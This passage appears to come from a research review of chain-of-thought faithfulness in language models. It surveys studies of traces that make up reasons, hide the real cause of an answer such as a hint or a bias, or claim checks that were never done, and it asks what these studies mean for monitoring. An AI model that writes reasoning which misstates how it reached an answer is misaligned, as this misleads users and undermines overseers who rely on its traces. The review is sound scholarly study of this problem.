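A simpler change is to swap the two names in a comparison. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on subjects such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, but sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time.

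Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

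One contradiction could be an accident of sampling, so the researchers collected ten responses to every question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all the questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was one where this leaning favoured the wrong answer.

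In a larger sample of 200 responses to each question, Gemini answered no 198 times to the first version and 126 times to the reversed version. Its accuracy was therefore 99% on the first version and at most 37% on the reversed one.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13% of the 4,834 in the dataset. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. All of these models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates are too small to interpret with confidence. Before they refined the filter, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

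Letting Claude use more tokens for thinking slightly increased its rate of unfaithful reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, whereas with 64,000 it invented reasons to answer yes or no.

### What a contradiction shows, and what its absence doesn't

Contradictory answers can be evidence that a model's reasoning trace is unfaithful. Suppose the first trace is right that the model based its answer on the hemispheres. The same rule gives yes to the reversed question, but the model answered no. Either the model did not base its first answer on the hemispheres, or something made it switch rules for the second. When the switches repeatedly favor the model's general leaning, that leaning is the best explanation, and it appears in neither trace.

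Another possible explanation is that different wording leads the model to recall different facts, in which case each trace could accurately report what the model recalled. This fits some of the data, since in about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across models) the stated facts changed but the form of argument did not. For example, a model might give one film two different release dates. But in a median of 18% of pairs only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also argue that the facts change too selectively to be random recall errors, since the model states the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the version where the error supports the answer it leans towards.

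Even in this clear case, Gemini may have reached its answer by relying on the argument it had written, that "south of" means little across continents. The trace would then describe the last stage of the process accurately but leave out why Gemini produced that argument.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A model that simply remembers that Argentina is south of India will answer both questions correctly, even if it makes up the latitudes in its trace. A leaning towards no can only show up where it leads to wrong answers. The copying model would pass as well: add "A friend says the salt flat is further south" to both questions, and it will answer no and then yes, copying both times. Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. (Whether it is strictly necessary is doubtful,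 for the reasons given earlier.)

### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

In a separate study, Arcuschin and colleagues left the questions unchanged and collected correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, excluding problems whose answers were easy to guess. A judge model identified the steps each written argument depended on and checked for clearly illogical moves that were not acknowledged in the trace. The researchers then reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

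One of these problems is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, answered n = 1. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

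This is a failure of step validity, like the special-case arguments on IneqMath. It may also be unfaithful, because the trace presents what looks like a guess as the result of an examination. As further evidence, the researchers report that the strongest models classified their own shortcuts as illogical in a separate conversation. That is less convincing, because a model can miss an error while writing and still spot it when asked to look for one. Memorised solutions don't fully explain the shortcuts, since they also appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

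### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They ran the hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces that led to a switched answer didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other measures to the traces that failed this test.

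One measure replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed this measure, and 60% did for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. The other measure makes the model unlearn a single step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces that this measure could assess passed, whatever the task and hint. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

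So the three measures disagree about the same traces. This supports the case against relying on hint tests alone, but it doesn't show that the traces that failed them are faithful. The other two measures test whether the answer depends on the trace, and an answer can depend on a misleading trace.

The second experiment gave each model more chances to mention the hint. If traces omit it only because they are selective, other samples should include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and calculated

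faithful@k = E[1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)].

n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and E is the average over questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the chance that k responses drawn at random all omit the hint. If 40 responses switch and 4 mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.88.

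With the professor hint, Gemma's score neared 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference to any of the three models with the metadata or black squares hints. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat results as a sign of real unfaithfulness. They argue that if mentions occurred at random, the scores should grow similarly for every hint.

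The formula doesn't support that argument very well. The score has to rise with k whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If every response had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 0.89. If the chance for metadata were 0.5%, it would be about 0.08, and the curve would look flat. Different rates of mention are therefore enough to produce both curves. Someone who reads only one trace would still usually find no mention of the professor.

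The judge's errors add to the doubt. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and taking the best of 16 responses gives it 16 chances to produce a false positive. With a 5% chance of a false positive on each response, the chance of at least one is 56%.

The third experiment, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and trace c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the trace that the model writes in response to it. Then

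direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)],

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

Suppose the pen question and its usual trace give £32 a probability of 0.05. Adding the friend's line but keeping the old trace raises it to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.20. Removing the friend's line but using the trace that the model wrote after seeing it gives 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.55. (These numbers are invented.)

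For traces that did not mention the professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect in all three small models on every task. With metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect, which fits the idea that a model can take the answer from the tag and write its reasons afterwards.

The indirect effect shows that the trace can help produce the answer, but not that it gives the real reasons for the answer. When the friend's £32 leads a model to write trace B, for instance, the hint can affect the answer entirely through the trace, even though the trace never mentions it. Some traces also state the answer, and a line such as "so the total is £32" would raise the probability of £32 whatever reasoning came before it.

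## Evidence from editing the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning trace without changing the question. Suppose a model writes 12 × 3 = 36 and reaches an answer of £30. A researcher changes the line to 12 × 3 = 38 and has the model continue from there. If the answer changes to £32, it depended on that line. If it stays at £30, the model may not have used the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is about how to interpret unchanged answers.

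### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences. They then ran four tests:

1. **Early answering.** Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences made no difference. Lanham and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.
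2. **Adding mistakes.** Have another model rewrite one sentence so that it contains an error, then let the original model continue from there. An unchanged answer is again taken as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.
3. **Paraphrasing.** Have a model that cannot see the question reword the beginning of the trace, then let the original model continue. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
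4. **Filler tokens.** Replace the trace with rows of dots. If accuracy rises above that of a direct answer, the model may be using the extra computation for reasoning that it doesn't write down.

The effect of cutting the trace short varied greatly between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace against how much of the trace it had, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the trace never changed the answer. The area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for ARC Easy, the easiest science set. When they added mistakes to the trace instead of cutting it short, the areas were 0.52 and 0.07.

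Without a trace, the model scored 28% on AQuA and 96% on ARC Easy, so it relied most on the trace where its accuracy without one was lowest. But greater reliance did not always mean a greater gain in accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area, although the trace raised accuracy there by only about one point. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks.

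Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of a mistake. In one example, the original trace multiplies 30% by 24% and correctly gets 7.2%. The edit changes 24% to 20%, and the model gets 6%, which is not an option, so it chooses 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the nearest option, but 7.2% is nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation.

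Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, and the dots did not help. The result for dots no longer holds for newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler text such as a row of numbers came first. This modest gain means that a recent model can do some useful computation that the text before its answer does not describe.

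Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of the tests as conclusive, because they had no independent knowledge of the model's reasoning.

### Open and silent recoveries

When an error in a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the text the model wrote after the error helps explain why. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a number in correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for maths word problems. When a model still reached the right answer, they labelled the recovery faithful if the text identified the error and unfaithful if the model continued with the right number without mentioning the error.

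All three models recovered more often when the altered number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while the increase in Claude and Llama was mostly in silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce the two kinds. But the labels come from the text alone, so the same internal check could also produce both, with the model mentioning it only some of the time.

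### How RFEval defines faithfulness

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this kind of edit to reasoning models, inserting altered steps to see whether they influenced the later steps and the conclusion. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven subjects. Each problem has a passage of plausible but flawed reasoning that points to a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the passages and GPT-5 screened them.

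Each model answers every problem twice. The first time, its output o consists of a trace r, an answer a and usually a short explanation e for the user. The second time, its trace begins with the flawed passage r′. The model continues from there, and its output o′ consists of new reasoning r_new, an explanation e′ and an answer a′.

For each part, o3 identifies the stance S, which is the answer that the part supports. Han and colleagues then check two properties:

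- **Stance consistency (χ)** is 1 if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that part. In the second run, the planted passage counts as the first part.
- **Causal influence (κ)** is 1 if the planted passage changed the stance of the reasoning or of the answer:

κ(o, o′) = 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a), and 0 otherwise.

A pair of outputs counts as faithful only if both outputs are consistent and the passage had an influence:

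RF(o, o′) = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′).

Han and colleagues score only the pairs in which the planted passage supports a different answer from the model's original trace, because otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the model had ignored the passage. They describe the result as behavioural evidence.

### Results by model and task

Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the scored pairs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful pairs, at 73%, and Mistral's Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26%. The share of faithful pairs did not consistently rise with model size. It rose from 42% to 73% between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32% to 27.5% between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

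The differences between tasks were just as large. The last two columns of the table show the main reasons for failure as shares of the unfaithful pairs. Most of the remaining failures were inconsistencies in the original output.

| Task | Faithful pairs | Failures: inconsistent after the edit | Failures: no causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 24% | 29% | 51% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 38% | 54% |
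| Understanding a text | 52% | 64% | 25% |
| Reading tables | 58% | 66% | 19% |
| Reviewing papers | 58% | 55% | 22% |
| Logic | 58% | 68% | 25% |
| Legal decisions | 70% | 58% | 25% |

Han and colleagues suggest that a model can't finish a piece of code or a calculation without fixing the error, whereas in law it can often defend the position it is given. The quality of the planted passages may also matter. People who reviewed a sample approved the passage in 13 of 20 judgements for code, 15 of 20 for mathematics and all 20 for law. A model can easily reject a passage that doesn't really lead to the wrong answer, though these samples are small.

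The overall share of faithful pairs also depends on how finely the output is divided. Han and colleagues normally treat the trace as one block. When they checked the stance of every step for two of the models, which gives each pair more chances to fail, the share fell from 73% to 47% for Qwen3-32B and from 58% to 31% for a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Han and colleagues also compared faithfulness with accuracy for each combination of model and task. After they controlled for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is not statistically significant but doesn't rule out a modest link. This result concerns averages, so it doesn't contradict the correlation of about 0.3 between correctness and the human labels for individual traces in FaithCoT-Bench. The scoring rule also tends to separate faithfulness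 from accuracy because, as Han and colleagues note, a model that faithfully follows a planted error will usually give a wrong answer.

### The part that consistency plays

Most of the unfaithful pairs failed because of stance inconsistency, especially in the second run. This is weak evidence of a link between inconsistency and unfaithfulness, because RFEval's formula makes every inconsistent output unfaithful by definition. We have to look at the components separately to learn how the two are related.

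Of the original outputs, 99% were consistent for Qwen3-32B and 93% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but only 73% and 56% of their pairs counted as faithful. The inconsistencies therefore appeared mainly after the edit, and their location varied by model.

For the two gpt-oss models, 86% to 88% of the breaks in the second run were between the planted passage and the model's own first words. The model wrote only one of the two conflicting parts, so these are not internal inconsistencies in the ordinary sense. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 63% of the breaks were between the new reasoning and the explanation that followed, with the model's own reasoning supporting one answer and its explanation another, much as in trace C. These breaks are better evidence that something unwritten affected the answer.

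Han and colleagues also tested two closed models on the mathematics problems and found that 87% of pairs were faithful for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13% for GPT-5.1. Causal influence was above 96% for both, so the difference came almost entirely from consistency after the edit, which was 87% for Claude and 10% for GPT-5.1 (16% in the paper's text). But they could not edit these models' hidden traces, so they presented the flawed passage as an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. GPT-5.1 often criticised the passage as someone else's work. For this reason, they left both models out of the main comparison.

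### When a model corrects the planted error

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment in which a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes you begin the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and gives you back control. If you finish truthfully with "French", the experimenter calls you unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from what the experimenter treats as your reasoning. nostalgebraist adds that the words planted in a model's reasoning may be ones it can identify as wrong and would never have written itself, so its response to them is weak evidence about the reasoning it writes unaided.

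RFEval's definition of consistency seems to allow for this, since a model may depart from the planted passage if it identifies the flaw. Causal influence is still required, however. Suppose that a model originally wrote trace A and answered £30, and that the planted passage says 12 × 3 = 38 and argues for £32. The formula gives these results:

| What the model writes next | Answer | χ(o′) | κ | Verdict |
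|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 − 6 = 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36." 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| 36 − 6 = 30, with no comment | 30 | 0 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| 38 − 6 = 32 | 30 | 0 | 1 | Unfaithful |
| "Wait, 12 × 3 is 34." 34 − 6 = 28 | 28 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |

A model that openly corrects the error fails the test because it returns to its original answer, but a model passes if it notices the error and then makes a mistake while correcting it.

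In one real case of this kind from the paper, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B first gave 4 as the minimum distance in a geometry problem. The planted passage contained an argument for 16. The model's new output rejected that argument because the question asks for the shortest distance, "not the square of it", and returned to 4. The evaluator recorded that the model had identified the flaw, so the output was consistent. But neither the reasoning nor the answer had changed from the first run, so κ is 0 and the pair counts as unfaithful under the formula.

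Han and colleagues regard open self-correction as faithful. In one of their examples, Magistral-Small rejects a planted argument about when a confession is inadmissible, writes "Actually, no!" and chooses the correct option. Under their formula, though, this pair is faithful only if the model chose a different option in the first run. The paper's answer to the objection therefore works for χ but not for κ.

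The low scores on code and mathematics may partly reflect how well the models repaired the errors. More than half of the failures on these two tasks were classed as a lack of causal influence (κ = 0). The formula gives this value only when the reasoning and the answer both match the original stance, as they do after a successful correction. Han and colleagues instead explain these failures as a change in the model's internal stance that the answer didn't follow, but the formula sets κ to 1 whenever the stance of the reasoning changes, whatever the answer does. The published shares don't separate open repairs from silent ones.

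It is also unclear whether the calculations always followed the printed formula. In a sample transcript, Claude replaces a planted formula for the number of diagonals in a polygon with the correct one and correctly answers 20 for an octagon. If Claude usually did this, its causal influence should have been low, but the reported figure is 99.6%.

### Added reinforcement learning

The problem with κ also affects RFEval's comparison of training methods. Han and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Xiaomi's MiMo and Olmo 3, at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, barely changed the share of faithful pairs for MiMo (59% to 60%) and lowered it for Olmo 3 (66% to 61%). Adding reinforcement learning then reduced the share to 46% for MiMo and 51% for Olmo 3.

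Han and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning encourages the whole response to be coherent, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly rewards the format and the final answer. To support this, they scored outputs from four DeepSeek models with an existing reward for laying out reasoning in steps. The average reward was 0.63 for consistent outputs and 0.67 for inconsistent ones, so this reward did little to encourage consistency.

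But a model that became better at catching errors would also score lower. The published breakdown for MiMo fits this explanation. It covers the version with both kinds of training and a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, for which 59% of pairs were faithful. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of failures of each type gives the following shares of all scored pairs:

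| MiMo version | Inconsistent after the edit | No causal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 22% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 15% | 37% |

The lower-scoring version was inconsistent less often after the edit. It scored lower because it returned to its original stance much more often. There is no such breakdown for the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so this doesn't settle what adding reinforcement learning did, but it makes the fall from 60% to 46% doubtful evidence that reinforcement learning made the traces less faithful.

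The formula could be repaired by counting an open correction as causal influence, since the planted passage clearly affected what the model wrote. But a model that could have given the answer before writing anything could also correct the error. Its correction would show that the passage affected its output, but not that its original answer had come from its original trace.

### Resistance as a strength

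Other researchers plant the same kinds of error but count it as a success when the model still answers correctly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, using 100 problems for each type of edit. They defined robustness as accuracy with the edit divided by accuracy without it. An arithmetic error lowered average accuracy from 96% to 78%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B and from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%.

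Other edits did less damage. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by about 3 points on average, and missing steps lowered them by about 2. Sometimes the false equation led to a wrong answer even though the model didn't adopt it. In a problem about someone who adds five squats a day, Ministral 8B was told that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. It didn't use that figure, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45. A test that only checks whether the answer changed would detect the edit's effect, but not that the model's error was quite different from the planted one.

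Three of their examples show how far robustness and RFEval's measure diverge:

- GPT-4o mini was told that 42 + 14 = 54. It halved the 54 and gave the wrong answer, 27.
- Gemini 3 Flash was told that 40 − 7 = 89. It called the 89 a typo, used 33 instead and got the right total.
- Mistral Large received the same error as Gemini. It announced that it would "correct any mistakes", recalculated the 33 without naming the mistake, and also got the right total.

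GPT-4o mini was the only model to fail by the standard of robustness and the only one that would pass by RFEval's formula. Robustness concerns whether the model reaches the right answer, and RFEval's score concerns whether its answer changes with the text. Neither measures faithfulness in the sense of a match between the text and the model's computation. Gemini's text, including the error, may well be an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Mistral's new calculation may be accurate too, though it leaves out what prompted the model to recalculate. The setting may also have made correction easier, since the models received the partial solution as part of the task and could treat the mistake as someone else's.

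In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited reasoning models' own traces. They tested nine open models on problems that all nine could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They made seven kinds of edit, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points in each trace. The model then continued each edited trace eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

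Most models recovered nearly every time. The smallest model did worst, and early edits did more harm than late ones. In a further test with up to five wrong steps, the two strongest models stayed above 99%. Because the models could already solve these problems, the results don't show how well they would handle errors in problems near the limit of their ability.

The models reacted to the edits before recovering. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and this share rose sharply after most edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, a model responded to a false claim about multiplying by 9 with "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Adding a wrong step also lengthened the traces of eight of the nine models by 9% to 32%. For reasoning models like these, an unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the trace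 had no effect.

Paraphrasing, which had made almost no difference in 2023, caused the most consistent fall in accuracy. Lanham and colleagues would have taken such a fall as a possible sign of information hidden in the wording. Von Recum and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that paraphrasing removed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", and that the models then continued in the same confident style. After the edit, about 8% of sentences expressed doubt, half the usual share, and several models wrote much shorter traces. A manual comparison of 100 paraphrases with their originals suggested that the content had survived.

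Adding the word "Wait" after a paraphrase raised robustness on logic problems by at most 3 points, so the loss of doubt may not be the whole explanation. But the result shows that wording can affect an answer without containing a secret message. The word "wait" is visible to any reader, and it seems to have helped these models find their mistakes.

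## Evidence from predicting the model's other answers

If a model's explanation gives the actual reasons for its answer, reading it should help someone guess the model's answers to similar questions. Simulatability is how well an observer can guess these answers. The pen question would be a poor test of simulatability, because if the voucher changes to £9, anyone can guess that the model will answer £27, whether or not they have read trace A. A useful test needs questions where the model's answer is hard to guess, and must compare guesses made with and without the explanation.

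In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues built such a test from seven datasets. In six of them, a model reads a short description of a person and makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. In the seventh, it decides which group a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each question has a similar partner. In the six sets of descriptions, the partner is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The test has four steps:

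1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It guesses how the first model will answer the partner question.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the partner question, and the researchers score both guesses.

The normalized simulatability gain, or the gain for short, is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

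gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

### Results from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain ranged from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, and it did not depend on whether the model's answers were right. Gemma 3 27B had a gain of 35%, even though it was right only about half the time on the six datasets with known answers, no better than chance.

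These figures come from the explanations in the models' responses, which sometimes came after the answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also scored the reasoning traces, which helped the predictors less than the explanations did. The traces were about five times as long, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find.

Larger models did not reliably do better. The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, reaching 36% at 32 billion parameters, but in the Gemma 3 family it peaked at 4 billion. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%. (Studies using other measures also disagree about the effect of size.)

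The average gain also differed by subject, at 43% on a set of diabetes questions and 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

For the ten models with published figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into a barrier, killing four men, saying that swerving would actively endanger the four women on the crossing. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, which its explanation did not mention.

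Some cases in that group are less clear. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have guessed right before they read the explanation, so some of them may already have been wrong. The model also answered each question only once, so an unusual answer would make a good explanation look misleading.

### Other models' explanations help nearly as much

To test whether explanations help only by giving the predictor more to think about, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 points for GPT-5. But the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

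One pair of questions shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, and Claude's stressed her low pay for someone with a degree. In the partner question, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's second answer correctly when given that model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's.

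Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. A simpler explanation is that the advantage comes from associations learned in training. A model that learned to associate short tenure with leaving will give tenure weight when it decides and cite it when asked for reasons, even if it has no access to what happened on that particular run.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of how edits to a prompt had changed Qwen's behaviour. Llama then predicted the effects of new edits on Qwen as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the models were answering yes-or-no questions, not writing explanations, but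 it makes the simpler explanation more plausible.

Much of the shared benefit may come from correcting the predictors' bias toward expecting a change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Any competent argument for the original answer could have this effect by making that answer sound settled.

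### The predictor also affects the score

Stronger predictors gained less from the same kind of explanation. By the formula above, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 23% to 24%, while the three open predictors gained 33% to 36%. The stronger predictors already guessed well from the question and answer alone.

A predictor may also ignore the explanation and answer the question on its own. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that small text classifiers would assign. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the labels were right more than 70% of the time, even though the researchers chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Adding explanations changed few of the predictions.

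When Poché and colleagues hid the names of the labels, the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed those names and didn't describe how the classifier worked. A high score can therefore mean that the explanation revealed other useful information. A low score can mean that the predictor didn't use the explanation. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might behave differently.

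Hase and Potts rewarded models for traces that support predictions of the model's other answers. They warned their predictor that the model's accuracy was imperfect. Such warnings may not be enough, because Poché and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to simulate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

### Why answer stability limits the gain

Even a perfect explanation can't make a random answer predictable. The best any predictor can do is guess the model's most common answer every time, and its accuracy will then equal the model's answer stability. Suppose again that accuracy without the explanation is 0.80. If the model gives its most common answer 92% of the time, the highest possible gain is

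(0.92 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.60.

If stability drops four points to 88%, the ceiling drops to 0.40. An explanation that provides half of the possible improvement would then score 0.20 instead of 0.30, although it is just as informative relative to what a reader could learn.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling for two models by sampling many answers to each question. The ceiling was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen's gain was 36%, or 46% of its ceiling, and Gemma's was 35%, or 38% of its ceiling. Randomness can't account for most of the shortfall, because both gains were far below their ceilings.

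The practical ceiling for an explanation may be even lower. Karvonen and colleagues point out that some effects of editing a prompt may be impossible to predict without running the model. For example, a small change in wording can rename a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. They filtered such cases out of their test because they did not expect a reader to predict them from anything that people can currently put into words about the model.

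### Training models to reason briefly

Long traces are expensive, so developers train models to write shorter ones. The obvious worry is that the models will leave out reasoning that mattered. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B. They trained each model on about 2,200 competition maths problems, using reinforcement learning and three ways of encouraging brevity:

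- **ThinkPrune** cuts every response off at a fixed length before checking the answer. Responses already under the limit get no extra reward for being shorter.
- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- **GLP**, a group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem and rewards the correct ones for being shorter than the rest.

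They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all. They measured the gain on the same seven datasets, this time using the traces as the explanations.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With L1, Olmo's traces became about 70% shorter and its gain dropped from 38% to about 21%. But GLP made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter while its gain rose from 30% to 33%, and ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo's by 29% without reducing either model's gain. With the 3,000-token target, Olmo's gain fell by 18 points, although its traces were nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's with GLP.

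Across the 15 settings, the change in the gain had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in answer stability and 0.46 with the change in trace length. The first figure is partly a matter of arithmetic, because lower stability lowers the ceiling. The second is too uncertain, with only 15 settings from three models, to show whether length had an effect of its own. The ceilings help to separate the two influences. The last column of this table is the gain divided by its ceiling:

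| Model and training | Answer stability | Gain | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 90.9% | 29.8% | 66.4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 90.9% | 33.1% | 67.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 89.1% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 84.9% | 23.0% | 49.2% | 47% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 91.9% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 53% |
| Olmo 3 7B, L1 with 3,000 tokens | 83.2% | 20.3% | 47.1% | 43% |

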